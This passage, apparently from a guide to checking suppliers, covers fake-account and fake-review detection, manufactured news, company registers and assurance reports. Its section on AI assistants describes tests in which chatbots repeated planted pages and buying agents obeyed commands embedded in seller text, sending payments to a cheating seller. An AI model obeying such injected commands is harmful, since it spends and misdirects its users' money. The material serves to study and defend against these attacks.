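Íntegro, the system that Boshmaf and colleagues built, first predicts which real users are likely to accept a friend request from a fake account, using data such as how many friends they have and how long ago they last updated their profiles. It then gives all of those users' links less weight, so less trust passes through them to the fakes. Forgers can make their own accounts look normal, but they don't control how their victims behave. On the same 2014 snapshot, 95% of the 20,000 accounts Íntegro ranked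 lowest were fake. Each team tested its own system, but the gap between 43% and 95% is far too large to be due to sampling.

Íntegro still gets worse as fakes win more friends, and like SybilRank it does badly if a forger befriends the checked accounts. Both rely on mutual friendships, so they don't suit sites where people can follow others without being followed back. Both also had to exclude new members, because honest newcomers have few friends too. At Tuenti, Boshmaf and colleagues excluded anyone who had joined in the previous 30 days, which gives a fake account a month to operate before it is ranked.

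*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, a method for detecting fake accounts in their first month, which was tested on Facebook. It looks at whom a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond, because people respond differently to fake and real users. After a few requests, it could rank a randomly chosen fake account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one over 90% of the time.

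### Reviewers in common

Customers on a review site don't befriend each other, so investigators need another kind of link. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, whose study of paid Amazon reviews appears earlier, linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both.

Products with bought reviews tend to share reviewers because their sellers recruit from relatively small groups. Suppose two unrelated products have 200 reviews each. If their reviewers were drawn at random from 6 million customers, the expected number in common would be 200 × 200 / 6,000,000, or less than 0.01. If both sellers had recruited from the same Facebook group of 16,000 members, it would be 2.5. Real shoppers don't choose at random, since somebody who buys a camera may well buy a case, but the difference is so large that overlap among genuine shoppers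 rarely hides it.

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues compared the roughly 1,500 products whose sellers they had seen recruiting reviewers with 2,714 competing products. For each product, they calculated how many reviewers it shared with other products, how well connected those other products were, and how often those products shared reviewers with each other. They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the other 20%, then did the same with other kinds of evidence.

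| Evidence | Review buyers caught | Other products flagged | Overall accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% | 82% | 5 |
| Ratings, timing, review length and similar data | 75% | 14% | 81% | 5 |
| Words used in the reviews | 56% | 7% | 77% | 8 |
| Photographs | 34% | 21% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Everything together | 83% | 12% | 86% | 7 |

The paper presents shared reviewers as the best single kind of evidence, but on these figures they barely beat ratings and timing, and a flag based on wording is stronger evidence. The better argument for using shared reviewers is that they are harder for a seller to avoid. A seller can hide suspicious timing by ordering reviews more slowly. The reviews in this study date from before ChatGPT, and a seller can now have a model vary the wording for free. To avoid sharing reviewers, a seller needs people with established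 Amazon accounts who haven't reviewed for other cheating sellers, and the recruiting groups have a limited supply of them.

Some of the 2,714 competitors may also have bought reviews without the researchers noticing, in which case the true rate of false alarms is lower than the table shows. Still, the classifier isn't accurate enough to be the only basis for punishing sellers. If sellers buy reviews for one product in ten, only about 44% of the products flagged using all the evidence would have bought reviews. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues suggest that Amazon push suspected products down its search results instead of banning them. Bans would hurt wrongly accused sellers and tempt others to buy fake reviews for a competitor to get it banned.

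A site can start looking for review buyers without a list of known ones. The team sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups, using shared reviewers and review data but no information about who had bought reviews. Two of the groups held 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those the trained classifier flagged as buying reviews. This is weaker evidence than the table because it compares one algorithm's results with another's, and both used much the same data.

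Platforms can link accounts using data that outsiders can't see. If forty accounts sign in from one phone, or pay with one card, they probably have one owner. Cao and colleagues mention an earlier system that found spammers' email accounts through the internet addresses they shared. An address alone is weak evidence, because everyone in an office or student hall may share one, and a forger can route each account through a different connection. Getting many cards is harder, but in the paid-review trade each reviewer uses their own phone and card, and Amazon doesn't see the PayPal payment that would expose the arrangement.

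Timing can also link accounts. If the same thirty accounts review the same five businesses in the same five weeks, chance is a poor explanation. However, honest people also act together. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and memes align people's behaviour without anybody organising it. Similarly, a restaurant that appears on television will get a burst of reviews from strangers that evening, but the programme wouldn't explain why the same strangers also reviewed a locksmith and a dental clinic.

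Newer systems combine these links with the text. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes one called FraudSquad, which is designed to catch AI-written spam reviews. It places each review in a network of related reviews and adds a language model's numerical summary of the review's wording.

### Accounts that AI agents run

Running hundreds of believable accounts used to take a person hundreds of hours, which served as an informal version of Douceur's resource test. AI agents (programs that can operate software and complete tasks by themselves) have greatly reduced the human time required.

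In September 2026, the New York Times reported on campaigns from China, Iran and Israel in which AI agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating posts. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the story, hundreds of agents built networks of fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, using freely downloadable Chinese models that no company can switch off. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and drew nearly 80,000 followers. But American officials and security researchers called the campaigns crude, and the platforms and intelligence agencies traced them.

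A Tel Aviv company behind one of the Israeli campaigns said it had bought 10,000 accounts for AI agents to use, but that only about 1,000 worked and the agents' comments had not been very successful, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The company maintains that it was doing defensive research, so it had a motive to play down the results. If its figures are right, each working account cost ten times the list price, or $2.60 at American rates. That price is a real obstacle for someone who wants a million accounts, but not for a sham business that wants 300 reviews.

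Language models also weaken detectors that judge accounts one at a time. Older detectors rely on bots repeating themselves and behaving the same way every day. Wang and Lin (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, argue that bots driven by language models don't follow these patterns and noticeably lower the performance of leading detectors. They have reason to stress the problem because they are introducing their own detector, but *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a separate experiment, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network of such bots. Published accuracy figures may have been too high even before these bots appeared. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) notes that researchers often test detectors on a random sample of users, most of whom post rarely and look nothing like bots. A fairer test would use honest people who post as often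 as bots do, and data from a later period than the training data.

Coordinated accounts are also getting harder to detect. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research showing that these accounts now vary the intervals between their posts and copy the language of the communities they join. It proposes looking for changes in an account's behaviour over time. This could help identify accounts that a forger has bought. For example, if an account that used to post about gardening starts praising camera suppliers in three languages, it has probably changed hands. But an account that one agent has run from the start may never show such a change.

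It is uncertain how far this will go. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of agents that coordinate by themselves, infiltrate communities and fake consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) says that the components exist, including memory, consistent personas and adaptive planning, but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. Both papers concern politics. Forging reviews is easier, because a reviewer's account needs only a few plausible posts a month and rarely has to hold a conversation.

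Agents can therefore supply long and varied histories, but forgers will still find it hard to avoid reusing accounts. A dealer who serves one client must recover the full cost of 300 good accounts from that client. A dealer with 100 clients, like the one in Singapore who sold AI-written reviews, can spread the cost so that each client pays a hundredth, but then the 100 businesses share reviewers and a site can spot the cluster. A site that watches for overlap forces the dealer to buy new accounts for every client, which adds little expense if an account costs 26 cents but much more if it must have two years of purchases behind it.

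Rented accounts are harder to detect than invented ones. A rented account belongs to a real person, so it has real friends and a genuine history, and SybilRank would rank it as probably real. It can be detected only if it is reused, and an account rented out once or twice leaves almost no evidence.

### Credentials that prove a person is unique

Douceur's solution was a trusted authority that certifies each identity. A proof-of-personhood credential applies this to people by showing that an account belongs to a person who has no other account on the same site. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues made a detailed case for such credentials in a 2024 paper, *Personhood credentials*. They require that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that nobody be able to use it to trace what that person does on different sites.

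Cryptography can satisfy both. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a person who has not had a credential before, and signs a secret key on her phone. When she joins a review site, the phone combines the key with the site's name to produce a code, and proves mathematically that the code came from a key the issuer signed, without revealing which one. She always gets the same code on the same site, so the site would notice a second account. Another site gets a different code, so the two sites can't match up her accounts.

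If a review site required such credentials, a phone number would no longer be enough to create a fake account. A forger would need a living person's cooperation for each account, so running 300 agents with invented biographies would take 300 people. The credential wouldn't show that any of those people had bought a camera. The paid reviewers on Amazon were mostly real people with one account each, and those people would all have qualified.

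People could also rent out their credentials. If each of 300 people wanted $5, a set of accounts would cost $1,500. That is about 19 times the price of 300 American phone verifications, but only about a twentieth of what a sham could make from the camera deal. A dealer could lower the cost by using the same 300 people for many clients, but the site could then find those clients through their shared reviewers, so credentials and network methods work better together. Issuers can make renting riskier, for example by requiring a fresh face scan each time, though this reduces convenience and privacy.

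Privacy is the most common objection to one-per-person credentials. To ensure nobody enrols twice, the issuer has to record something unique about each person. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, uses iris scans, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting them in the country. People can't change their irises if the data leaks. Credentials also prevent some legitimate uses of a second account, such as reviewing a former employer from an account that friends don't know about.

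Credentials also exclude people. Hundreds of millions have no official identity document, and others have no smartphone or live far from anywhere they could enrol. Sites that discounted reviews from people without a credential would hurt honest suppliers whose customers live in poorer countries, possibly including a foreign camera supplier.

A government that issues credentials could issue them to people who don't exist, and two of the campaigns in the New York Times report were state-backed. A site that accepts several issuers depends less on any one of them, but a person can then collect a credential from each, and the site's checks are only as strict as those of its least strict issuer.

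### Working from the outside

Platforms seldom share the device, payment card or sign-in records that would link accounts, but public reviews can still contain evidence of coordination. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to look for recruited reviewers on Amazon. Their method found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked most suspicious, 87 were for products they had also seen in Facebook groups that recruit reviewers.

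When the researchers applied the method to a large collection of Amazon reviews from 2023, about one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase fit a pattern that strongly suggested recruitment. Among all five-star reviews, it was nearly one in five. These estimates count every review that fits the pattern, and some of those reviews will be honest. The 92.2% figure also doesn't measure how many honest reviewers the method flags. But 87 out of 100 is a strong result, and the true figure could only be higher if some products recruited through channels the researchers weren't watching.

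The camera wholesaler can do a small version of this by hand. On many sites, clicking on a reviewer's name shows what else that person has reviewed. The wholesaler picks 40 of the supplier's 300 reviewers at random and lists the other businesses each has reviewed, with the dates. Suppose 14 of the 40 have also praised the same locksmith in Leeds, dental clinic in Cardiff and removal firm in Glasgow. Few genuine wholesale camera buyers would have used all three, so the overlap suggests that one party controls those 14 accounts.

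The comparison with other firms matters as much as the count, because genuine reviewers can overlap too. Customers of a small-town shop will review the same local restaurants, and trade buyers may all use the same few suppliers. The wholesaler should therefore also check the reviewers of two competitors on the same site, preferably of similar size and from the same area. If those reviewers have nothing in common beyond a popular courier company, the overlap among the supplier's reviewers needs an explanation other than shared location or trade. At two minutes a profile, the three samples take about four hours, or much less if an AI tool reads the pages and fills in the table.

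Fourteen out of 40 is 35%, which suggests about 105 of the 300 reviews come from the cluster. The wholesaler should count all 105 as one item of evidence, from someone who was probably paid. The other 195 may come from customers, or from accounts the same dealer has used only once.

The wholesaler can also look into the other firms that the cluster has reviewed. If the locksmith and the clinic have closed, or have complaints about missing deliveries, that is some evidence that the dealer's customers are unreliable. If they are ordinary businesses, the supplier may also be an ordinary business that bought some praise. The wholesaler should also check whether the same accounts have posted one-star reviews of the supplier's competitors, and save copies of the pages before anyone deletes them. The platform's staff can check a reported cluster against their own records, but they are unlikely to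 answer before the offer expires.

Some sites let reviewers hide their other reviews, and others never show them. If nearly all the supplier's reviewers have hidden histories and the competitors' reviewers don't, that is mildly suspicious. If the site hides everyone's history, the wholesaler can't tell how many people are behind the reviews, and should weigh them roughly according to what an account there costs.

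## Checking news coverage and answers from AI search

Adverse media screening, which banks also call negative news screening, searches for news that reviewers' histories won't show, for example that a supplier's director was convicted of fraud abroad or left his last company's creditors unpaid. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, British industry guidelines recommend it as an extra check that firms may apply to riskier customers, but don't prescribe how to do it. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes the practice in detail in its *Negative News Screening FAQs* (May 2022).

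### How banks screen the news

A bank first decides whose names to search, usually the customer's and its owners'. It then chooses which crimes matter, such as money laundering or bribery, and how far a case must have gone to trigger an alert. If it includes allegations as well as convictions, it will get many more alerts, and some will turn out not to matter. It also chooses which publications to search, how far back to go and how often to repeat the search.

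Software then compares the names with the articles. Common names match many strangers, so the bank adds rules, such as requiring the date of birth in the article to be within a year of the customer's. Names from other alphabets are also hard to match, since Tchaikovsky can appear as Czajkowski or Chaykovskiy. An analyst reads the remaining articles and decides whether they concern the customer and whether they matter. The Wolfsberg Group doesn't want banks to reject everyone who has negative coverage. A bank can still accept a customer if it investigates the allegation and is satisfied that it is false.

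The camera wholesaler can do a simple version by searching the web for the names of the supplier and its director, along with words such as "fraud" or "unpaid". The Wolfsberg Group warns that search engines were not designed for this purpose and may list the most relevant pages far down the results.

Finding no reports of wrongdoing is only weak evidence that a supplier is genuine, because journalists rarely write about small firms. Suppose the press has reported wrongdoing by 2% of genuine suppliers and 10% of shams, many of which trade under new names. A clean search has a likelihood ratio of 98 / 90, or about 1.09. It raises odds of 9 to 1 that the supplier is genuine to 9.8 to 1, still short of the 10 to 1 required for the camera deal. A real report of wrongdoing has a ratio of 0.2 and lowers the odds to 1.8 to 1, so the search is worth doing for the few cases where it finds something.

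### Separate reports and separate observers

The Wolfsberg Group lists the usual signs of a reliable source, including editorial oversight, political neutrality, precise details such as dates and figures, correct spelling and a well-kept website. It also treats a report as more reliable if other reputable outlets carry related material.

The group published this list six months before ChatGPT came out. Anyone can now produce correct spelling, precise figures and a tidy website in minutes. Agreement between outlets still counts if each one found out the fact for itself, but ten matching articles may all be copied from one account. Newspapers have always reprinted agency stories, but the cost of printing used to limit the number of copies.

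The FAQs mention duplicates, but as a reason to check whether a screening tool raises several alerts for the same story. Duplicates waste analysts' time and can mislead those who take them for confirmation of the story.

### How coverage is manufactured

Jean-Marc Manach, a French investigative journalist, started listing AI-generated news sites in 2024 after Google sent him to sites whose journalists did not exist. He had found about 75 by that May and 1,000 by February 2025. The count passed 4,000 by July 2025 (Waugh, 2025, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*). A year later he had found 15,000 in French and about 1,500 in English (Jordaan, 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*).

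NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had counted 3,749 sites in 16 languages by the same month. Its total is lower partly because, as The Decoder explains, it counts a site only if AI produced a significant share of the content, the site doesn't disclose this, and the layout makes the articles look like ordinary journalism. Software from Pangram, whose detector an earlier section covers, picks out candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts remove the false positives. When it had counted 3,006 sites, NewsGuard estimated growth of 300 to 500 a month. Since one journalist has found four times as many sites in French alone, NewsGuard's figure is best read as a minimum.

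Most of the sites in Manach's list exist to earn advertising money, and their owners have no interest in helping a camera supplier. But many of their articles are translations or paraphrases of real reporting, reworded so that search engines won't treat them as duplicates. A story, true or false, can reach dozens of sites this way, and the different wording makes the copies look like separate reports to a checker.

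Manach attributes more than 75% of the sites to fewer than 300 publishers, mostly individuals or tiny firms. If that holds for the 15,000 French sites, these publishers run more than 37 each on average. Some use their sites to sell links that raise a customer's position in search results or its chance of appearing in a chatbot's answer.

Paid articles predate AI-generated ones and often appear in real publications. Becheru, an analyst at the due diligence firm Sqope Intelligence, warns that many mainstream and specialist outlets sell space for promotional pieces that look like news, sometimes with only a small disclaimer at the end. Buyers usually target business publications. Even a true article, such as a profile of the owner's charity work, can push a critical report down the search results. Becheru names no case and sells the kind of research he recommends, but any reader of the business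 press can find such pieces.

Getting coverage through a press release takes even less deception, because websites short of material publish releases under their own names, often without visiting the company or calling anyone.

### Journalists who do not exist

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to improve articles and write emails pitching them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the seven names in about a dozen outlets (also reported in Antoniuk, 2026: *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026.

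One of them, a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), the publisher didn't check who the writer was because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied his paper with columns for years. PeaceVoice hadn't noticed the deception either, and has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

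An editor who had checked might still have been fooled. The invented writers had biographies and earlier articles, and several had social media accounts, but the same operators had made all of these, so they were not independent evidence that the writers existed. Better evidence was available for two of the names. Transparency information on Hoskins's accounts showed activity from Iran, although he claimed to be American. The name "Michael Harrison" had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

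The campaign placed fewer than seven articles a month, which a few people could have managed without AI. OpenAI found that the operation closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. The case is therefore better evidence that editors don't check their contributors than that AI has flooded the press. The articles were also opinion pieces about a war, whereas a sham supplier would want a trade magazine to print something factual about its warehouse. It is unclear whether a magazine would check that more carefully.

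Placing articles in established outlets seems to work better than using fake social media accounts. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the campaigns aimed at such outlets apparently reached a wider audience.

Fake publications can also involve real people. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in the same report, operatives ran a research centre whose staff in Latin America apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. Tom's Hardware describes The Wire by Acutus, a news site that used bots with invented bylines to interview real people by email. An AI detector classified 69% of its 94 articles as entirely machine-generated. So a genuine quotation from an expert doesn't prove that a reporter wrote the article.

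### Burying bad news and inventing it

Manufactured coverage can protect a bad company by hiding bad news about it. In 2023, the journalists' network Forbidden Stories reported in its *Story Killers* series on leaked files from Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation company whose clients included people with criminal records. Eliminalia filled websites that looked like news outlets with harmless stories mentioning its clients' names, to push critical articles down in search results. A bank that read only the first page of results could have missed those articles. Most of this happened before modern chatbots, so someone had to pay for the text.

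Fabricated coverage can also hurt an honest company. Manach describes one search specialist who published thousands of articles a day, some of which falsely accused French hypermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat or rotten food washed with bleach. The AI model had invented the claims, and the man apparently wanted clicks and had no grudge against the shops. Manach has also seen human journalists repeat inventions from such sites, so a checker would then find the claim in a real publication. A big hypermarket chain can deny the story in the national press, but a small food wholesaler might just stop getting replies from new customers.

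Castro reports that corruption appears in under 1% of fake news about companies, while unethical lobbying and breaches of regulations account for almost 15%. A compliance analyst should therefore be careful with vague reports that a firm "failed to comply".

Guilty parties benefit from this uncertainty too. Castro describes how corrupt officials dismiss accurate reports as fake news. If the camera supplier claims that an unfavorable article is AI-generated, it should be able to point to a specific error in the article, such as a court case that doesn't exist.

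### Tracing a report to its origin

The wholesaler can judge both praise and accusations by tracing them back to whoever first made the claim.

1. Find the earliest version. Put a distinctive phrase from each article into a search engine in quotation marks, search separately for the key figure or name, and sort what comes back by date. Publishers can backdate pages, so an important date needs checking against a web archive (a later section covers this).
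2. Ask who could have observed the fact. A court reporter can observe a conviction, and a former employee can observe unpaid wages. If an article names nobody who was in a position to know, it is only the publisher's claim.
3. Collapse the copies. Articles that share a quotation, an odd phrase or a mistake probably share an origin. Count them once, as with any evidence from one hand.
4. Check the outlet and the author behind each version that remains.

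For step 4, Manach looks more at the data around an article than at its style. He checks how many articles the author publishes and at what hours, since he has seen one "journalist" produce 500 in a day. He looks up the publisher named in the site's legal notice, then searches for other sites with the same registered owner or advertising account number, because publishers of AI sites tend to run many. Next.ink, the French outlet he works for, offers a free browser extension that warns users when they open a site on its list.

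An author's photograph and qualifications are worth a few minutes' checking. Vanguard reports how investigators exposed "Dr Manuel Godsin", a commentator invented to spread Russian messages. Reverse image searches, which look for other copies of a picture, linked his photographs to an apparently real man in St Petersburg with a legal background, whose known qualifications didn't match Godsin's. A search with no results proves little, because an AI-generated face would have no earlier copies to find.

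Manach avoids automatic AI detectors because he thinks they make too many mistakes. The better ones are more accurate than he suggests, but they still wouldn't help much here, because an AI-written article, like an AI-written review, can be true.

### Twelve articles, two sources

Suppose the wholesaler finds twelve articles about the camera supplier, all reporting that it opened a large warehouse near Rotterdam in March. After an hour of tracing, the list looks like this:

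| Articles | What the tracing shows | Who could have seen the warehouse | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press release on the supplier's website, March 3 | The supplier | Supplier |
| 2 to 6 | Five news sites that printed or reworded the release within three days | Nobody at the sites | Supplier |
| 7 | Trade magazine, with an added quotation that the director sent by email | The director | Supplier |
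| 8 | Profile in a business magazine, marked "partner content" at the bottom | The director | Supplier |
| 9 | Blog post summarising the trade magazine | Nobody | Supplier |
| 10 | List of "top camera wholesalers" that copies a sentence from the profile | Nobody | Supplier |
| 11 | Local newspaper, whose reporter toured the building for a story about new employers | The reporter | Newspaper |
| 12 | Regional website that reprinted the newspaper's story | Nobody | Newspaper |

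Ten articles come from the supplier and two from the newspaper, so there are two sources, of which only the newspaper is independent.

A careless checker who gave each of the 12 articles a modest likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplied them would get about 130, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to nearly 1,200 to 1. Suppose that local reporters have toured the premises of 20% of genuine suppliers and 5% of shams. The newspaper story then has a ratio of 4, and the press release adds nothing because any sham could write one, so the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1. This is comfortably above what the deal needs, but it depends entirely on one reporter. The wholesaler should check that the newspaper existed before March and covers other things, and that the reporter works there.

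A buyer should also check what the reporter saw on site. If the newspaper describes six employees in a half-empty unit but the press release promises 5,000 cameras a month, the reporter's visit supports the claim that the supplier exists but casts doubt on its claimed size.

Bad news is often easier to confirm than good news, because it tends to leave official records. If an article reports a conviction, there should be a court, a date and a judgment. When three websites repeat an accusation and none names a court, a victim or a document, the wholesaler should treat it as one anonymous claim and ask the supplier about it before turning the deal down.

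### When an AI assistant does the search

Many people would now skip all this and ask an AI assistant whether the supplier is trustworthy. The assistant searches the web, reads some of the pages and writes an answer with a few links. This saves time, but it merges the twelve articles into one paragraph, so the reader no longer sees that ten of them have the same wording.

In October 2026, the American broadcaster NPR tested how ChatGPT handles manufactured news. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported on a network of sites that looked like local newspapers and promoted candidates for the House of Representatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in roughly half of its responses about competitive races (19 responses).

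When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and described his published plan as the most detailed. It linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which presents itself as a local news site but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote a single candidate. For each candidate, there is also a second site that publishes opinion articles only about them. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites.

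NPR's test shows where ChatGPT got its material, but not whether the sites changed its answers. McCann may really have had the most detailed plan. Measuring the sites' effect would require asking the same questions with and without them.

*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes a test that the BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran in early 2026. He published an invented article on his own website that ranked him among the best hot-dog eaters in technology journalism and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim to people who asked about the subject, though Anthropic's Claude did not. The article clearly caused these answers, since no other page could have supplied the claim. But the test used one page on a frivolous subject, and it doesn't show how often planted pages succeed when genuine ones disagree.

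Deceptive content is riskier when an AI agent does the buying, because a person may not read the agent's reasoning before the money is spent. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which AI agents search for sellers, negotiate and pay on behalf of customers. Some sellers claimed false awards, invented customer numbers, or inserted text meant to give the buyer's agent commands. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted everything, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted nearly everything except the strongest commands. But GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the cheating seller when it used such commands. The two smaller models also bought more from that seller when it only made false claims about its credentials or popularity.

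Those models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. The experiment is still a warning to businesses that use the cheapest available model for purchasing.

### What developers have fixed

Developers have made most of their measurable progress against text that tries to command an agent. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025), Anthropic reported that such attacks on its browsing agent succeeded about 1% of the time in its own tests with Claude Opus 4.5. It called this a significant improvement but said a meaningful risk remained. The company trains the model to recognise and ignore the commands, and separate software scans what the agent reads.

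Refusing commands found in its sources doesn't protect an AI assistant from an ordinary lie. A press release about a warehouse that doesn't exist contains no commands, so the assistant has to judge whether the source is in a position to know, which is the same problem the wholesaler has.

Better ranking of sources can help. According to Huo, Google's products avoided promoting the imitation local news sites that ChatGPT cited, so an AI company can apparently filter out at least some of them. But Manach found that AI had generated almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Google Discover, Google's personalised news feed, recommended most in the summer of 2025. A search company that does well on an election that reporters are watching might still do badly on searches about camera wholesalers.

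### Why little-known firms are most exposed

The effect of planted pages depends on how many other pages exist on the subject. Twenty planted pages make up 0.4% of the total for a national retailer with 5,000 genuine pages about it, but 87% for a camera supplier with three. Planting them costs the same in both cases, but an assistant that reads ten pages about the supplier may find only planted ones.

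Germain's hot-dog ranking had no competing sources. Local politics may be similar, since few outlets compare the affordability plans of candidates in one Michigan district, but NPR didn't test this explanation.

The companies that most need checking are usually new, small or foreign. Journalists have mostly ignored them, so an AI assistant has few pages to draw on. Honest start-ups are just as exposed, because a rival needs only a few pages of accusations to dominate what an assistant finds.

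The wholesaler can still save time by giving the assistant narrower jobs. If asked "Is this supplier trustworthy?", the assistant is likely to summarize whatever the supplier has published. The wholesaler would do better to ask for a list of every article about the supplier, with each one's date, author and earliest version, and the person who observed what it reports. Current models are good at comparing texts, so an assistant can group most copies of the same article in a few minutes. The wholesaler should then open the two or three pages the conclusion depends on.

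The wholesaler can also ask the assistant for claims about the supplier that don't come from the supplier's own website, press releases or interviews. If the assistant finds none, the wholesaler knows only what the supplier has chosen to tell it, however many pages repeat the supplier's claims. Asking a second assistant is a weak check, because both may read the same pages.

A simpler safeguard for a business that uses a buying agent is to let the agent choose only among suppliers that a person has already checked, and to require approval for the first payment to anyone new. The agent can then compare prices and delivery dates, and a false award on a website can at worst lead it to choose the wrong genuine supplier.

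## Checking company filings and assurance reports

A reliable news story can often be traced to an official record, such as a court judgment or an entry on a company register. Many company registers record the information they receive without anyone checking whether it is true, although people give official records extra weight because a public body keeps them.

### What a register entry proves

Until 2024, staff at Companies House, Britain's company register, checked that forms were complete but had no general power to refuse one because its contents looked false. A businessman, Kevin Brewer, demonstrated the weakness by setting up companies that listed politicians as directors without their knowledge. He made no secret of it, and in 2018 he became the first person in Britain convicted of filing false information with the register, in a case that cost him more than £12,000.

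False filings can also be made in bulk. In 2024 it emerged that somebody had filed about 800 forms falsely stating that about 190 companies had paid off secured loans. Anyone relying on those forms would have thought that no lender had a claim on the companies' property. Filling in such forms doesn't require fluent writing, so AI makes less difference here than for reviews, though an AI agent could do it faster than a person.

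A register that verifies identities proves more than one that only records, but only for some entries:

| Entry | Registrar only records | Registrar verifies identities |
|---|---|---|
| Company number and start date | Reliable, because the registrar created them | The same |
| Director | Somebody typed this name | A person with this name passed an identity check |
| Owner | The company named this person | The person exists, but may be standing in for somebody else |
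| Address | The company gave this address | The same |
| Accounts | The company filed these figures | The same |

Registering a British company online costs £100, which a fraudster hoping to make £30,000 will pay. Finding the camera supplier on the register therefore barely raises the odds that it is genuine, though failing to find it would lower them a great deal.

Filings are most useful when they contradict the sales pitch. If the supplier claims ten years in the trade but reported to the register that it was dormant until last spring, one of the two statements is false. The wholesaler can check the register for free in five minutes.

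### Britain starts verifying identities

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to question, reject and remove suspicious filings, and introduced identity checks. Since November 18, 2025, new directors of British companies have had to prove who they are before taking up the role, and new owners with significant control must do so soon after they appear on the register. Existing directors and owners had a twelve-month transition period.

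People can verify their identity through a government service that compares their face with their passport or driving licence photo, at a Post Office, or through a registered agent such as an accountant. Each person gets one code to use for every company they are involved in, so Companies House can link a director's companies even if the forms spell the name differently.

The transition period ended only last month, so it is too early to judge the effect on fraud. The number of people who have verified wouldn't show that effect, because a paid stand-in can pass the check too. Registering an invented director used to be easy, but a fraudster now needs a living person willing to show a face and a passport, a dishonest agent, or a deepfake good enough to fool the software.

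To check whether the director is a stand-in, the wholesaler can look up their other appointments on the register. A director of forty unrelated companies at one address may be lending out their name. The identity check doesn't cover the company's accounts or trading activity.

### Finding the beneficial owner

A company's beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. British law counts anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. American law counts anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it.

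Suppose that a foreign holding company owns 60% of the camera supplier, and that Anna and Ben each own half of the holding company. Each indirectly owns

50% × 60% = 30%

of the supplier, so both would count under the American definition. British law counts an indirect stake only if the person has a majority stake in the company in between, and half isn't a majority. The British register may therefore name neither of them, unless they act together or control the supplier in some other way. Nobody in this example has lied.

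The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required most small companies in the United States to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, starting in January 2024. In March 2025, after a year of lawsuits, FinCEN dropped the requirement for every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they didn't have to name American owners. FinCEN's estimate of the number of reporting companies fell from about 32 million to about 12,000.

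The wholesaler lost little by this, because the database was never public. Police lost a place to look up owners, and banks lost a second record to compare with what a customer told them about ownership, though that record also came from the customer and FinCEN didn't verify it. Anyone checking an American supplier now depends mostly on state registers, and popular states for incorporating, such as Delaware and Wyoming, don't ask for owners' names.

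### What a SOC 2 report is

Company registers don't record how well a firm protects its customers' data, so if the wholesaler wanted to keep its customer list on another company's servers, it would probably ask that company for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. In this assurance report, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, the procedures that keep data safe, such as cancelling a departing employee's password. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main membership body, sets the standards.

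*SOC Audit Using Third Party Assurance Together* (2026), by the audit firm Forvis Mazars, distinguishes Type I reports, which cover whether controls are well designed, from Type II reports, which also cover whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

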